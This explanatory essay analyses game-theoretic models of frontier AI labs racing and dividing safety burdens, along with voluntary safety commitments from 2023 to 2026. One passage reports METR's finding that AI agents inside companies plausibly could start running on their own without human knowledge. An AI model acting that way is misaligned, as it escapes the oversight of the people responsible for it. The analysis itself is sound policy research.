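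If everyone else contributes enough to be safe, a student who withholds one expensive chip saves €0.95 and adds one chance in R of losing €15, where R is the width of the range in chips. Withholding pays if R is more than 15/0.95, or about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared ranges narrower and wider than that.

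| Threshold | Groups that removed all risk | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding disaster. In the 140–160 version, every group was certain to fail.

Nobody knows within anything like 7 percent how much safety work would prevent an AI catastrophe, so fear alone is unlikely to keep the labs cooperating. A law can set a limit that everyone knows and penalize crossing it, even though it can't reveal where the real danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg similarly recommend trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol.

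Companies differ from these students in ways that could make cooperation easier or harder. The students played with a few tens of euros from the researchers, while a company may have billions at stake and managers who answer to investors. After each round, Milinski's and Tavoni's students saw what everyone had paid, whereas labs know little about their rivals' safety spending. But companies can sign contracts, lobby for laws and deal with each other for years. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a vague threshold weakens cooperation than they are of how often companies would cooperate.

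### The same race for people and language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared people and language models in a game about AI development. The people came from a separate experiment by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, and they never played against the models. In each round, two companies choose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moves a company forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earns 1.4 more in that round, whatever the rival does. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one.

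The company in front wins a prize of 100, or the two split it if they are level. The winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is the fraction of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version.

Even at 90 percent, a company can gain by taking a little risk. If both companies choose Safe for nine rounds, each earns 59. If one company chooses Unsafe once and its rival always chooses Safe, that company earns about 99 on average, because it wins the whole prize with a 10 percent risk of a setback.

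| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

People's play varied widely around the average. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play and found people in all of them, while the two Claude models nearly always followed one of two patterns that began with both sides choosing Safe. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of a person's next choice, whereas the level of risk was the best predictor for two of the Gemini models. A theoretical model in which successful strategies spread through a population predicts 98 percent Unsafe play at the middle risk level and 2 percent at the highest, but Domingos and Han found no clear difference in how people played at those two levels.

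The models' choices also depended heavily on the prompt. When GPT-5-nano was leading a race with three to five players, it chose Unsafe 6 percent of the time if the prompt described its executive as cautious and 63 percent of the time if the prompt described the executive as risk-taking. Such numbers are a poor guide to how a lab's model would advise its managers, and an even worse guide to what the managers would do.

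The game also leaves out the shared danger. A company that finishes behind never suffers a setback, however many risks it took, and the winner's risk depends only on its own choices, so no company can free-ride on a rival's safety.

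## One lab slows and its rivals do not

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei agreed (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). A lab that pauses alone does much worse than one that pauses with its rivals. Gan calculates the difference in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using a model in which three labs share one danger and compete for one prize.

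### Three labs, one danger and one prize

The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, and each lab puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and the rest into serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, and a year of safety research removes about 64 percent of the danger at every later stage. A slower lab therefore reaches each new level of capability better prepared, but it also spends longer at each level.

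The three labs are identical, and when they move at the same speed, each creates a third of the danger. If any of them causes a catastrophe, all three lose everything. If they survive, each has a business worth B, and one also wins commercial leadership, a prize worth 3B. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

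With every lab at full speed, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. That figure, the 18 months and the number of labs come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them only "for the sake of example". The split of compute is also an assumption. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cites the 2026 accounts of a frontier lab that spent at most 27 percent of its compute budget on serving paying customers, compared with 45 percent in the model. The results stay the same if the labs' full-speed research share is higher or lower than 50 percent, which makes this gap less important.

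### What a month's delay has to achieve

Gan measures the danger as a cumulative hazard H, where the labs' chance of surviving is e^(−H). A hazard of 1.39 means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Cutting the hazard by 0.01, or 1 percent in Gan's units, multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.01, which raises a lab's expected payoff by about 1 percent. V is the cut in hazard when all the labs take one month longer.

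Suppose a common rule delays every lab by a month. No lab's chance of winning the prize changes. Each lab's expected payoff rises by V because survival is more likely, and falls by the monthly discount rate r, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent, because the money arrives later. The labs therefore gain from the delay if V is at least r.

Now suppose that only one of N labs takes the extra month. Three things happen to its expected payoff:

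- It rises by only V/N, because the lab's own research creates only one Nth of the danger.
- It falls by r, as before.
- It falls by κ(N−1)π/N, because the lab is now a month behind. Here κ is how strongly the prize depends on arrival dates, 7.5 percent a month, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake, which is one-half.

With three labs, a month's delay lowers the delayed lab's chance of winning by 0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1.67 percentage points. Since the prize is worth 3B, the lab loses 0.05B, which is 2.5 percent of its expected stake of 2B.

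The lab accepts the month if V/N is at least r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π.

With Gan's numbers, the right-hand side is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent. A racing lab needs a month of delay to remove 33 times as much danger as the three labs would need if they decided together.

Of the 8.3 percent, 0.25 percentage points come from ordinary impatience, another 0.5 from the lab ignoring the two-thirds of the benefit that goes to its rivals, and the remaining 7.5 from the contest for the prize. The last figure overstates the contest's effect. The lab's own loss from falling behind is only 2.5 percent, which triples in the formula because the lab counts only a third of the safety it creates.

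Gan also removes the two forces one at a time. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the labs would slow until the probability of catastrophe was 12 percent, close to the 6 percent under the best common rule. If they still competed for the prize but each counted all the harm from its own research, the probability would be 33 percent. So the contest accounts for 91 percent of the extra risk if it is removed first and 39 percent if it is removed second, an average of 65 percent.

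Nobody has measured κ. Gan chose the value that makes 50 percent research each lab's best choice when its rivals do the same. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race this hard despite a 75 percent risk. Labs might also race because their managers think the risk is much lower, and the calibration cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### What the lone lab pays

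The three labs do best under a common rule that has each put 0.06 percent of its compute into capability research. That is close to a halt, but compute doubles every six months in the model and the takeoff period lasts 69 months under this rule. By the end, 0.06 percent of a lab's compute is more than all the compute it had at the start. If the rule could delay arrival by at most a year, the best share would be 7.7 percent and the risk would be 47 percent.

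When one lab adopts the 0.06 percent share alone, its two rivals cut their research only from 50 percent to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 percent to 57 percent, a reduction 27 percent as large as the common rule would achieve.

Gan doesn't report what this costs the lone lab, but the paper's formulas are enough to calculate it. With the numbers filled in, a lab that spends x percent of its compute on research arrives in month T, where

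2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/x).

T is 69 months at 0.06 percent and 20 months at 35 percent, so the rivals arrive 49 months earlier, or about four years. A lab that is d months behind two rivals who are level with each other wins the prize with probability 1/(1 + 2e^(0.075d)). A 49-month gap therefore reduces the lab's chance of winning to 1.3 percent, from one in three when all three labs are level.

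The table adds two milder cases. Its research shares and risks are Gan's, and its arrival dates and chances of winning the prize come from the two formulas.

| Lone lab's research | Rivals' research | Lone lab arrives | Rivals arrive | Lone lab's chance of the prize | Risk | Risk if all three did the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | month 18 | month 18 | 33% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | month 28 | month 18 | 19% | 68% | 52% |
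| 5% | 44% | month 33 | month 19 | 14% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | month 69 | month 20 | 1% | 57% | 6% |

The lone lab loses less than the third-to-last column might suggest, because survival is worth a lot to it. By Gan's payoff formula, slowing to 0.06 percent leaves it about 21 percent worse off than racing. Each rival's payoff more than doubles, since it is safer and has almost an even chance of the prize. If all three slowed to 0.06 percent, each lab's payoff would be more than three times what it is in the race. But a lab that then went back to 50 percent while the others kept to the limit would gain another 41 percent, and the others would lose two-thirds of what they had. These payoffs have the same structure as the three-lab Prisoner's Dilemma at the start.

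A moderate slowdown hurts the lone lab far less. At 10 percent research, its better odds of survival almost exactly offset its worse odds of winning the prize, so its payoff hardly changes. The risk is 7 points lower, so a lab that cares at all about people outside the industry would have a good reason to slow down that much alone.

These payoffs leave out the revenue a lab earns along the way. A lab that slows down has more compute to sell to customers, which would reduce its loss. But it would be selling an older AI system, and investors might stop paying for new chips. In the model, the lab's compute keeps doubling for almost six years no matter how far behind it falls.

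The lab that slows might not stick to its plan either. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a player's position in the race and the opponent's actions, though these findings come from exploratory analysis rather than tests planned in advance.

### Whether rivals follow

Gan's rivals slow a little because each now expects to win the prize about half the time, so each has more to lose in a catastrophe. With three labs, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow too if the prize is worth more than 3B, and makes them speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's baseline the prize is worth exactly 3B, so a small slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others.

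*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives a more hopeful account. It models firms that divide resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three researchers work, the paper finds that if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off.

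The two results differ less than they seem to. In Gan's model, with a prize above 3B, a lab that committed to a slightly lower speed would lose almost nothing directly and would gain from its rivals' response. But at least in the baseline, one lab could not come close to the common rule's result by slowing a lot. Both accounts also require rivals to believe the commitment, which is hard to achieve when the lab can quietly speed up again.

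Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when enough firms are in the race, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A catastrophe would harm a firm even if it had left the race, so it may as well try to win. Such a firm could keep racing and still sincerely ask for a rule that binds everyone.

### More safety spending, or no secrets

A regulator might require more safety research without limiting capability research. Gan tries raising every lab's safety share from 5 percent of compute to 25 percent. The labs respond by raising capability research from 50 percent to 75 percent, all their remaining compute, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on capability research, the risk would be 4 percent.

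The labs speed up because safety research has made speed less dangerous, much as drivers might go faster in a car with better brakes. They also speed up if safety research becomes 25 percent more productive. The risk would fall from 75 percent to 63 percent if the labs kept their original speed, but because they go faster, it falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tests, the added speed cancels between a quarter and a third of the reduction in risk.

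The jump to 75 percent research is probably too large, since it leaves no compute for customers. It happens because labs in the model gain nothing from serving customers. Real labs need revenue from customers, so they could not speed up as much. Labs in the model also cannot choose how much safety research to do, so the model cannot show whether a lab would free-ride by cutting its own.

Publishing everything has a much larger effect in the model. If every lab released its capability findings at once, they would all work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would then bring the whole industry's arrival forward and add to the whole industry's danger in the same proportion, so a lab deciding how much research to do would face the same trade-off as the labs deciding together. The condition for accepting a month's delay becomes V ≥ r, as under a common rule, but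 without a regulator having to set any lab's research share.

In practice, publication would fall short of this. If labs published after three months, a lab could keep a three-month head start, which multiplies its odds against a rival by 1.25. Labs could also keep their best findings private, and foreign competitors would read whatever was published.

The AI Futures Project uses the same idea on a smaller scale. It would require labs to put perhaps 25 percent of their compute into research whose results they publish. A lab that secretly wanted to use this compute for capability research would pay for all of it and share the benefits with every competitor. The plan limits domestic publication to safety research, partly because publishing all US AI research would be less desirable without an international deal. The AI Futures Project also warns that labs forced to reveal too much might keep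 their most advanced code out of safety experiments, making the research less useful.

### If the danger is smaller

Gan repeats the main calculation with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed. Racing labs still go faster than a common rule would allow, but by a smaller margin. A month of delay now has to cut the hazard by 1.7 percent to satisfy a racing lab, which is about 7 times what the common rule requires, down from 33 times. The common rule lowers the risk from 25 percent to 4 percent. Averaged over the two orders of removal, the contest explains 44 percent of the gap, so labs' disregard for the harm to others now explains more than half.

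Below about 12 percent, impatience and disregard for others would be enough to make labs put more than half their compute into research, even without the contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than the model's figure, but they are close enough to 12 percent to make the contest's role uncertain. The model can't reproduce a 50 percent research share if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months.

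Gan also cautions that the inputs are illustrative and that each lab picks one research share and keeps it throughout, so none can react when a rival pulls ahead or stops. Gan adds that the comparison treats the labs alike, although a real leader and laggard would have different things to lose.

### When only the least careful lab matters

In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves 27 percent of the common rule's gain because the labs' risks add together. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes instead that catastrophe strikes if any player's technology crosses an unknown threshold, so the risk depends only on the least restricted technology. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology, and looser restrictions make that technology stronger in the competition that follows.

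A player that is more careful than a rival gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions until it matches the least careful player. In every equilibrium in which players don't randomize, all of them end up at the same level of restriction, even if one would accept almost no risk to win and another would accept a lot. The player that values winning most determines which levels can last.

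In Polborn's model, all players can settle at the same fairly safe level, because the player keenest to win knows that going further would raise its own risk too. But total recklessness is also always an equilibrium. It is the only equilibrium if the contest strongly favors whoever is slightly ahead, even when every player fears catastrophe far more than it wants the prize.

Models of this kind go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team whose skill minus safety is highest builds the first AI. The probability of a good outcome equals that team's safety level, so the precautions of the losing teams do not reduce the risk.

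Suppose three teams are competing, the largest possible gap in skill equals the advantage a team would gain by dropping every precaution, and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the probability of disaster is 67 percent. If every team knows everyone's skill, it rises to 75 percent, because a leader who can see a close rival takes more risks to stay ahead. If each team considers a rival's success only half as bad as a disaster, the probabilities fall to 33 and 53 percent.

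This seems to conflict with Gan's result on publication, but teams in the older model learn how good their rivals are without gaining any of their skill. A public leaderboard would resemble the older model, while publishing the research behind the scores would be closer to Gan's.

### Whether fewer labs would be safer

Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams usually add to the danger. Gan's labs likewise race harder as their number grows:

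| Number of labs | Hazard cut needed to accept a month's delay | Research share | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

These figures assume that each lab creates a smaller part of the danger when there are more labs. If the danger from each lab stays fixed, an extra lab may lead the others to do less research, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach the same conclusion for firms that divide a fixed pool of resources, because each firm puts more of its share into speed when it has more rivals.

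In Polborn's earlier model, by contrast, adding players beyond two makes catastrophe less likely. Suppose the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and being 1 percent stronger improves a player's odds against a rival by about 35 percent. In the safest equilibrium, the probability of catastrophe is then 42 percent with two players, 39 percent with three and 21 percent with ten. With more rivals, a little extra strength is less likely to win the prize, but the player that takes the risk faces the same loss if a catastrophe happens. A single developer would take no risk, because it would win anyway.

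One developer is better than two in all of these models, but the models differ on whether going from four labs to three would help. Even if it would, one lab would have to leave the race. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, because in a small market extra resources can go to safety as well as speed. The firms that left would receive none of that support and would bear most of the cost.

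## When the leading lab waits for its rival

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two labs that, unlike Gan's, can change speed at any moment. Labs that care only about profit would sometimes keep to a safe pace without a regulator, but the leading lab has to slow down first and let the other catch up.

### A safety line that moves

Each lab chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while neither lab is above the threshold. Once the more capable lab passes it, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both labs' profits. If the leader pauses above the threshold, its existing models remain dangerous until the threshold catches up to its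 capability.

Both labs can be on the line at once, so neither takes room from the other, unlike under the 3 percent ceiling in the opening example. They compete to be ahead. A lab with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB). If α is 2 and β is 1, an extra 0.1 of capability raises a lab's profit by about 22 percent and lowers its rival's by about 10 percent. The labs discount future profits at a rate r.

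Below the line, both labs race, because speed is free of risk there. Otherwise, the pacing strategy works as follows:

- A lab that is behind races until it is level.
- A lab that is ahead and on the line slows to speed g, so it stays on the line while its rival gains on it. If it is above the line, it pauses until the line or its rival reaches it. It waits in this way only if waiting is worth more to it than racing on.
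- Labs that are level on the line both move at speed g from then on. If they are level and slightly above it, both pause until it reaches them.

### What the leader gives up

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader is on the line and 0.1 ahead of its rival. The line moves at half speed (g = ½), α is 2, β is 1, r is 3, and the risk rises steadily with the leader's distance above the line. If the leader slows to half speed while the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader began with profits 35 percent higher than the follower's and now earns the same. Until this point the follower has given up nothing, but from here on both labs move more slowly than they could.

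The table compares this with three alternatives. Each figure is a lab's total discounted profit divided by its initial rate of earnings. Fudenberg and Koh report the leader's 0.3448 and 0.3396, and the other figures follow from their formulas.

| What the labs do | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both race for good | 0.3448 | 0.3448 |
| Leader slows, and both pace once level | 0.3699 | 0.4691 |
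| Leader slows, but the follower never does, so the leader races again once level | 0.3396 | 0.4282 |
| Both slow at once and keep the gap | 0.4000 | 0.4000 |

Compared with a race, pacing raises the leader's payoff by 7 percent and the follower's by 36 percent. The leader would do even better if both labs slowed together, because it would keep its advantage. But slowing the follower would not make anyone safer while the follower is behind, so the leader could ask for this only on grounds of fairness.

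In the alliance model, the party that wanted safety more bore the burden of providing it. Here the labs have the same interest in avoiding a disaster, and the leader bears the burden because only its restraint lowers the risk. Nobody assigns each lab's share, which depends on which lab happens to be ahead when the safety limit starts to matter.

The leader may lose its advantage more gradually than this example implies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario with two countries in which a follower six months behind takes twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, because the follower has less and less left to copy.

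### Three levels of risk

The three regions in Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem are easiest to see if the risk has the same value, λ, everywhere above the line and the other numbers from the example stay the same. When both labs race, each lab's profit grows at a rate of 2 from its own progress and shrinks at a rate of 1 from its rival's, for a net rate of 1. When both pace, the net rate is 0.5. Racing together therefore adds 0.5 to the growth rate but brings a risk of λ, so both labs prefer to pace if λ is above 0.5. In general, this cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β).

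A lab that slows alone gives up more. Its own progress now adds only 1 to its profit and its racing rival still takes away 1, so its profit stops growing. It has lost one unit of growth, so slowing without the rival's cooperation is worthwhile only if λ is above 1. In symbols, this second cutoff is (1 − g)α.

If two labs start level on the line, pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), or 0.4, and racing forever is worth 1/(2 + λ).

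| Risk λ | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.4 | Racing only |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.4 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.4 | Pacing only |

At a risk of 0.3, a lab that never stops racing gets a payoff of at least 0.435 whatever its rival does, so no promise or threat can make it accept 0.4. Each unit of time spent above the line then carries a 26 percent chance of disaster, which both labs knowingly accept. At a risk of 1.2, a leader at the line gains by slowing for a while even if its rival will never stop.

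### Why the middle case depends on expectations

At a risk of 0.8, both labs would rather pace, but racing is still the best reply to a rival that will always race. The first example also falls in this middle region. There, the leader gets 0.3448 from racing at once and 0.3699 from slowing if the follower stops gaining once they are level. If the follower races past that point, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety and gets only 0.3396. The leader's decision to slow therefore depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up.

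By these figures, slowing is the better bet if the leader sees at least a 17 percent chance that the follower will stop once it catches up, because a leader that turns out to be wrong can go back to racing from an equal position. If the lead were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the required chance would be 48 percent, since the leader would give up a larger lead by waiting.

A mistake is worse if a lab that stops cannot start again, perhaps because it has broken up its research teams. Fudenberg and Koh assume this in the earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, where they also suppose that some labs would never stop under any circumstances. If each lab thinks its rival is likely enough to be one of these, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both labs would have been willing to stop.

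### The threat of renewed racing

Once the labs are level, either could try to race ahead. Under the pacing strategy, the other lab would then race to catch up. At a risk of 0.8, a lab that kept racing for good would get 0.357 instead of 0.4, because its rival would keep up with it throughout.

Fudenberg and Koh also study a harsher rule, under which any departure from the common pace starts a race that never ends. When the risk never rises above the second cutoff, this threat can keep labs that start level on the line pacing forever if and only if each lab prefers pacing to a race. The result holds for a wide range of profit functions, which can differ between the two labs.

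Unlike the climate treaty members' threat to stop cutting emissions, the threat of an endless race is credible in the middle region, because a lab whose rival is racing for good does best to race as well. At a risk of 1.2, racing is no longer the best response and the threat would not be credible, but fear of the disaster is then enough to keep the labs on the line.

Some evidence suggests that people retaliate in this way, though it comes from a game with no shared danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which had 338 participants, found that the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent's unsafe choice. Players who were ahead also tended to choose more safely, as the pacing strategy prescribes, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

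### Hidden models and the cutoff lag

The analysis so far assumes that each lab sees its rival's progress immediately. In practice, a lab can use a model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between developing a model and deploying it. The rival sees the model only at deployment, which is also when the model begins to generate profit and risk.

A lab that cheats can now race for the whole lag while its rival keeps to speed g. By the time the rival finds out, the cheater has built a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival can race in response, but it can never close the gap because both labs have the same top speed.

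With the numbers of the constant-risk example and a risk of 0.8, Fudenberg and Koh's formula makes cheating worth

0.435 − 0.078e^(−2.3L).

With no lag, cheating is worth 0.357, the same as an ordinary race. Its value rises to 0.373 with a lag of 0.1 and 0.410 with a lag of 0.5. It passes 0.4, the value of pacing, at a lag of about 0.35, so pacing is an equilibrium if and only if the lag is no longer than that. At that lag, the cheater's lead is about 0.175, which keeps its profit 19 percent higher than in a race from a level start.

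The cutoff rises steeply with the risk, from about 0.09 at a risk of 0.6 to 0.61 at a risk of 0.9. Labs cannot sustain pacing if the risk is below 0.5, and once it reaches 1 they can sustain pacing at any lag.

These numbers don't translate directly into months. If one unit of time were ten years, the labs would discount profits at 30 percent a year and the cutoff lag would be three and a half years, longer than any lab is likely to hide a model. If one unit were a year, the cutoff would be about four months, but the discount rate would be far higher than any ordinary company's. The example shows why secrecy undermines restraint, but a regulator can't use it to determine how much secrecy is too much.

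A fixed delay in information may also hide more progress as research speeds up. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, which compares what people inside and outside AI companies know, points out that two months of information could cover much more progress during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a lab could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator follow its internal work. They mention METR, which tests frontier models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its access to the most capable internal models at all four. But the pilot's assessment period ended on March 16 and METR published in May, so a rival that relied on the report would have been two months behind. METR was also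 assessing the danger from AI agents inside the companies, not tracking who was ahead.

METR's findings also cast doubt on part of the lag model. METR concluded that agents deployed inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without human knowledge. If so, a hidden model can be dangerous before its release. A secret sprint would put the cheater at risk before it had gained anything, which should make cheating less tempting. It would also endanger the rival before the rival knew about the sprint.

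Delay causes a different problem in *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent. The first lab to stop makes no more progress, while its rival continues without knowing that it has stopped, so each lab would prefer to stop second. If labs learn of a rival's stop slowly enough, neither ever has to stop in equilibrium. In one numerical example from Fudenberg and Koh, this requires an average delay of more than 15 units of time, and a race has a 63 percent chance of ending in disaster within one unit. Faster news usually helps, but it can hurt when labs doubt each other, because each lab then loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped.

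### When the leader will not wait

A leader with a large lead may refuse to wait even when it can see everything. With constant risk, a leader on the line with a lead of G gets

1/3 + (1/15)e^(−6G)

from waiting. This is close to 0.4 when the lead is tiny and falls toward 0.333 as it grows. Racing is worth 0.357 at a risk of 0.8, so the leader waits only if its lead is under about 0.17. A lab that is further ahead races on, and its rival has no way to make it stop.

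The labs may also be too far above the line already. At a risk of 0.8, even labs that are equally capable will pause only if they are within about 0.05 of it. Farther above it, agreeing to pause would leave both worse off than racing, because they would give up too much growth and face the danger for too long before safety caught up. Raising the risk to 1.2 increases this distance only to 0.09, and no constant level of risk increases it beyond about 0.17, because a higher risk also makes the pause more dangerous. The "pacing only" region is therefore of little help if the most capable models are already well past the point where they are safe.

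Faster progress on safety would make pacing possible at lower levels of risk. If the line moved at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the two cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so a risk of 0.3 would be enough. The labs could also develop faster while pacing. But in this model safety advances without any effort from the labs. Real safety research takes staff and compute, and each lab could free-ride on the other's. A leader that had to fund the research as well as give up its lead would have less reason to wait.

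Both labs also know exactly where the safety limit is, unlike the students whose cooperation collapsed in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. If two labs disagreed about what was safe, each could see the other's ordinary progress as a breach, and they could start the race both were trying to avoid.

With a third lab, the leader would have to let two rivals catch up, and any one of the three could restart the race. Fudenberg and Koh note that one result from *Racing to Ruin*, an upper limit on how far labs go before stopping, also holds for more than two labs if each sees immediately when another stops. They don't offer a similar extension for the case where the leader slows and waits.

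Fudenberg and Koh point out that labs would find it easier to pace if they also counted the harm to everyone else. Labs that care only about profit may agree on something quite unsafe. If they are patient enough, the middle region has an equilibrium in which they take turns, with one racing past the safety line while the other waits. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but the public faces a danger that pacing would have avoided.

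## Voluntary commitments and clauses about competitors, 2023 to early 2026

Between 2023 and early 2026, frontier developers promised much safety work that few laws yet required. These promises, and what the companies did about them, are the best available evidence of how labs divide the burden of safety when nobody enforces a division.

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. All sixteen promised to test their models before release, share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, disclose their models' abilities and limits, study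 risks to society and apply AI to major social problems.

Each company decided how much to spend on meeting the commitments. Those that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful than any on the market in mid-2023, so a company that never trained such a model could sign at little cost.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included Chinese, Korean, French and Emirati firms. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, setting the thresholds above which it would consider severe risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

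The Seoul commitments therefore set no joint limit. Each company chose its own thresholds, much as each country sets its own contribution under the Paris Agreement, and nobody checked whether the permitted risks were tolerable in total. Of the twenty companies that had signed, METR counted twelve with published frameworks in early 2025.

### What the scores measure

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen signatories of the commitments on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The seven original signatories did better on average than those that joined later.

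In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks published under the Seoul commitments against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve for each criterion would have scored 52 percent. These scores are lower than those for the White House commitments because the standard is different, so they don't show that companies became less careful.

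The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight companies in December 2025 on a broader range of safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+, and five of the eight got a D or lower. Those five included DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had signed neither set of commitments, but also Meta and xAI, which had signed at least one.

The signatories clearly disclosed different amounts, but it is much harder to tell whether they carried similar burdens. A company with excellent security that it kept secret would score zero for protecting weights, while a thorough public report might take very little effort to write. Adobe and Salesforce also had less to do than OpenAI because they weren't training frontier models. Some of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. For example, AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023), an entry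 in a database of AI policy documents, summarizes a progress note that OpenAI published three months after the White House event.

### A small fund and a large promise

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs an AI Safety Fund for independent research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the Forum's members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fund began in October 2023 with a little over $10 million from the Forum's four founding members (Amazon and Meta joined later) and several philanthropists. The announcement did not give individual contributions, so outsiders can't tell how the companies divided the cost or how much the philanthropists covered.

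If the four companies had split a $10 million payment equally, Google's $2.5 million share would have equaled what its parent company took in every four minutes in 2023. Anthropic's revenue that year was roughly $100 million at most, so the same share would have been at least 2.5 percent of its annual revenue. The burden would have been much heavier for Anthropic than for Google, although neither would have been in financial trouble. NATO, unlike these companies, publishes the percentage each member pays into its common funds.

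In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had already secured to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years, and it set up a "superalignment" team to do the work. The pledge did not cover compute secured later. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, it would have sixteen times as much after four years, and a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 1.25 percent of the new total.

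The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Leike's parting complaint that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Leike also wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and never gave it anything close to the promised share.

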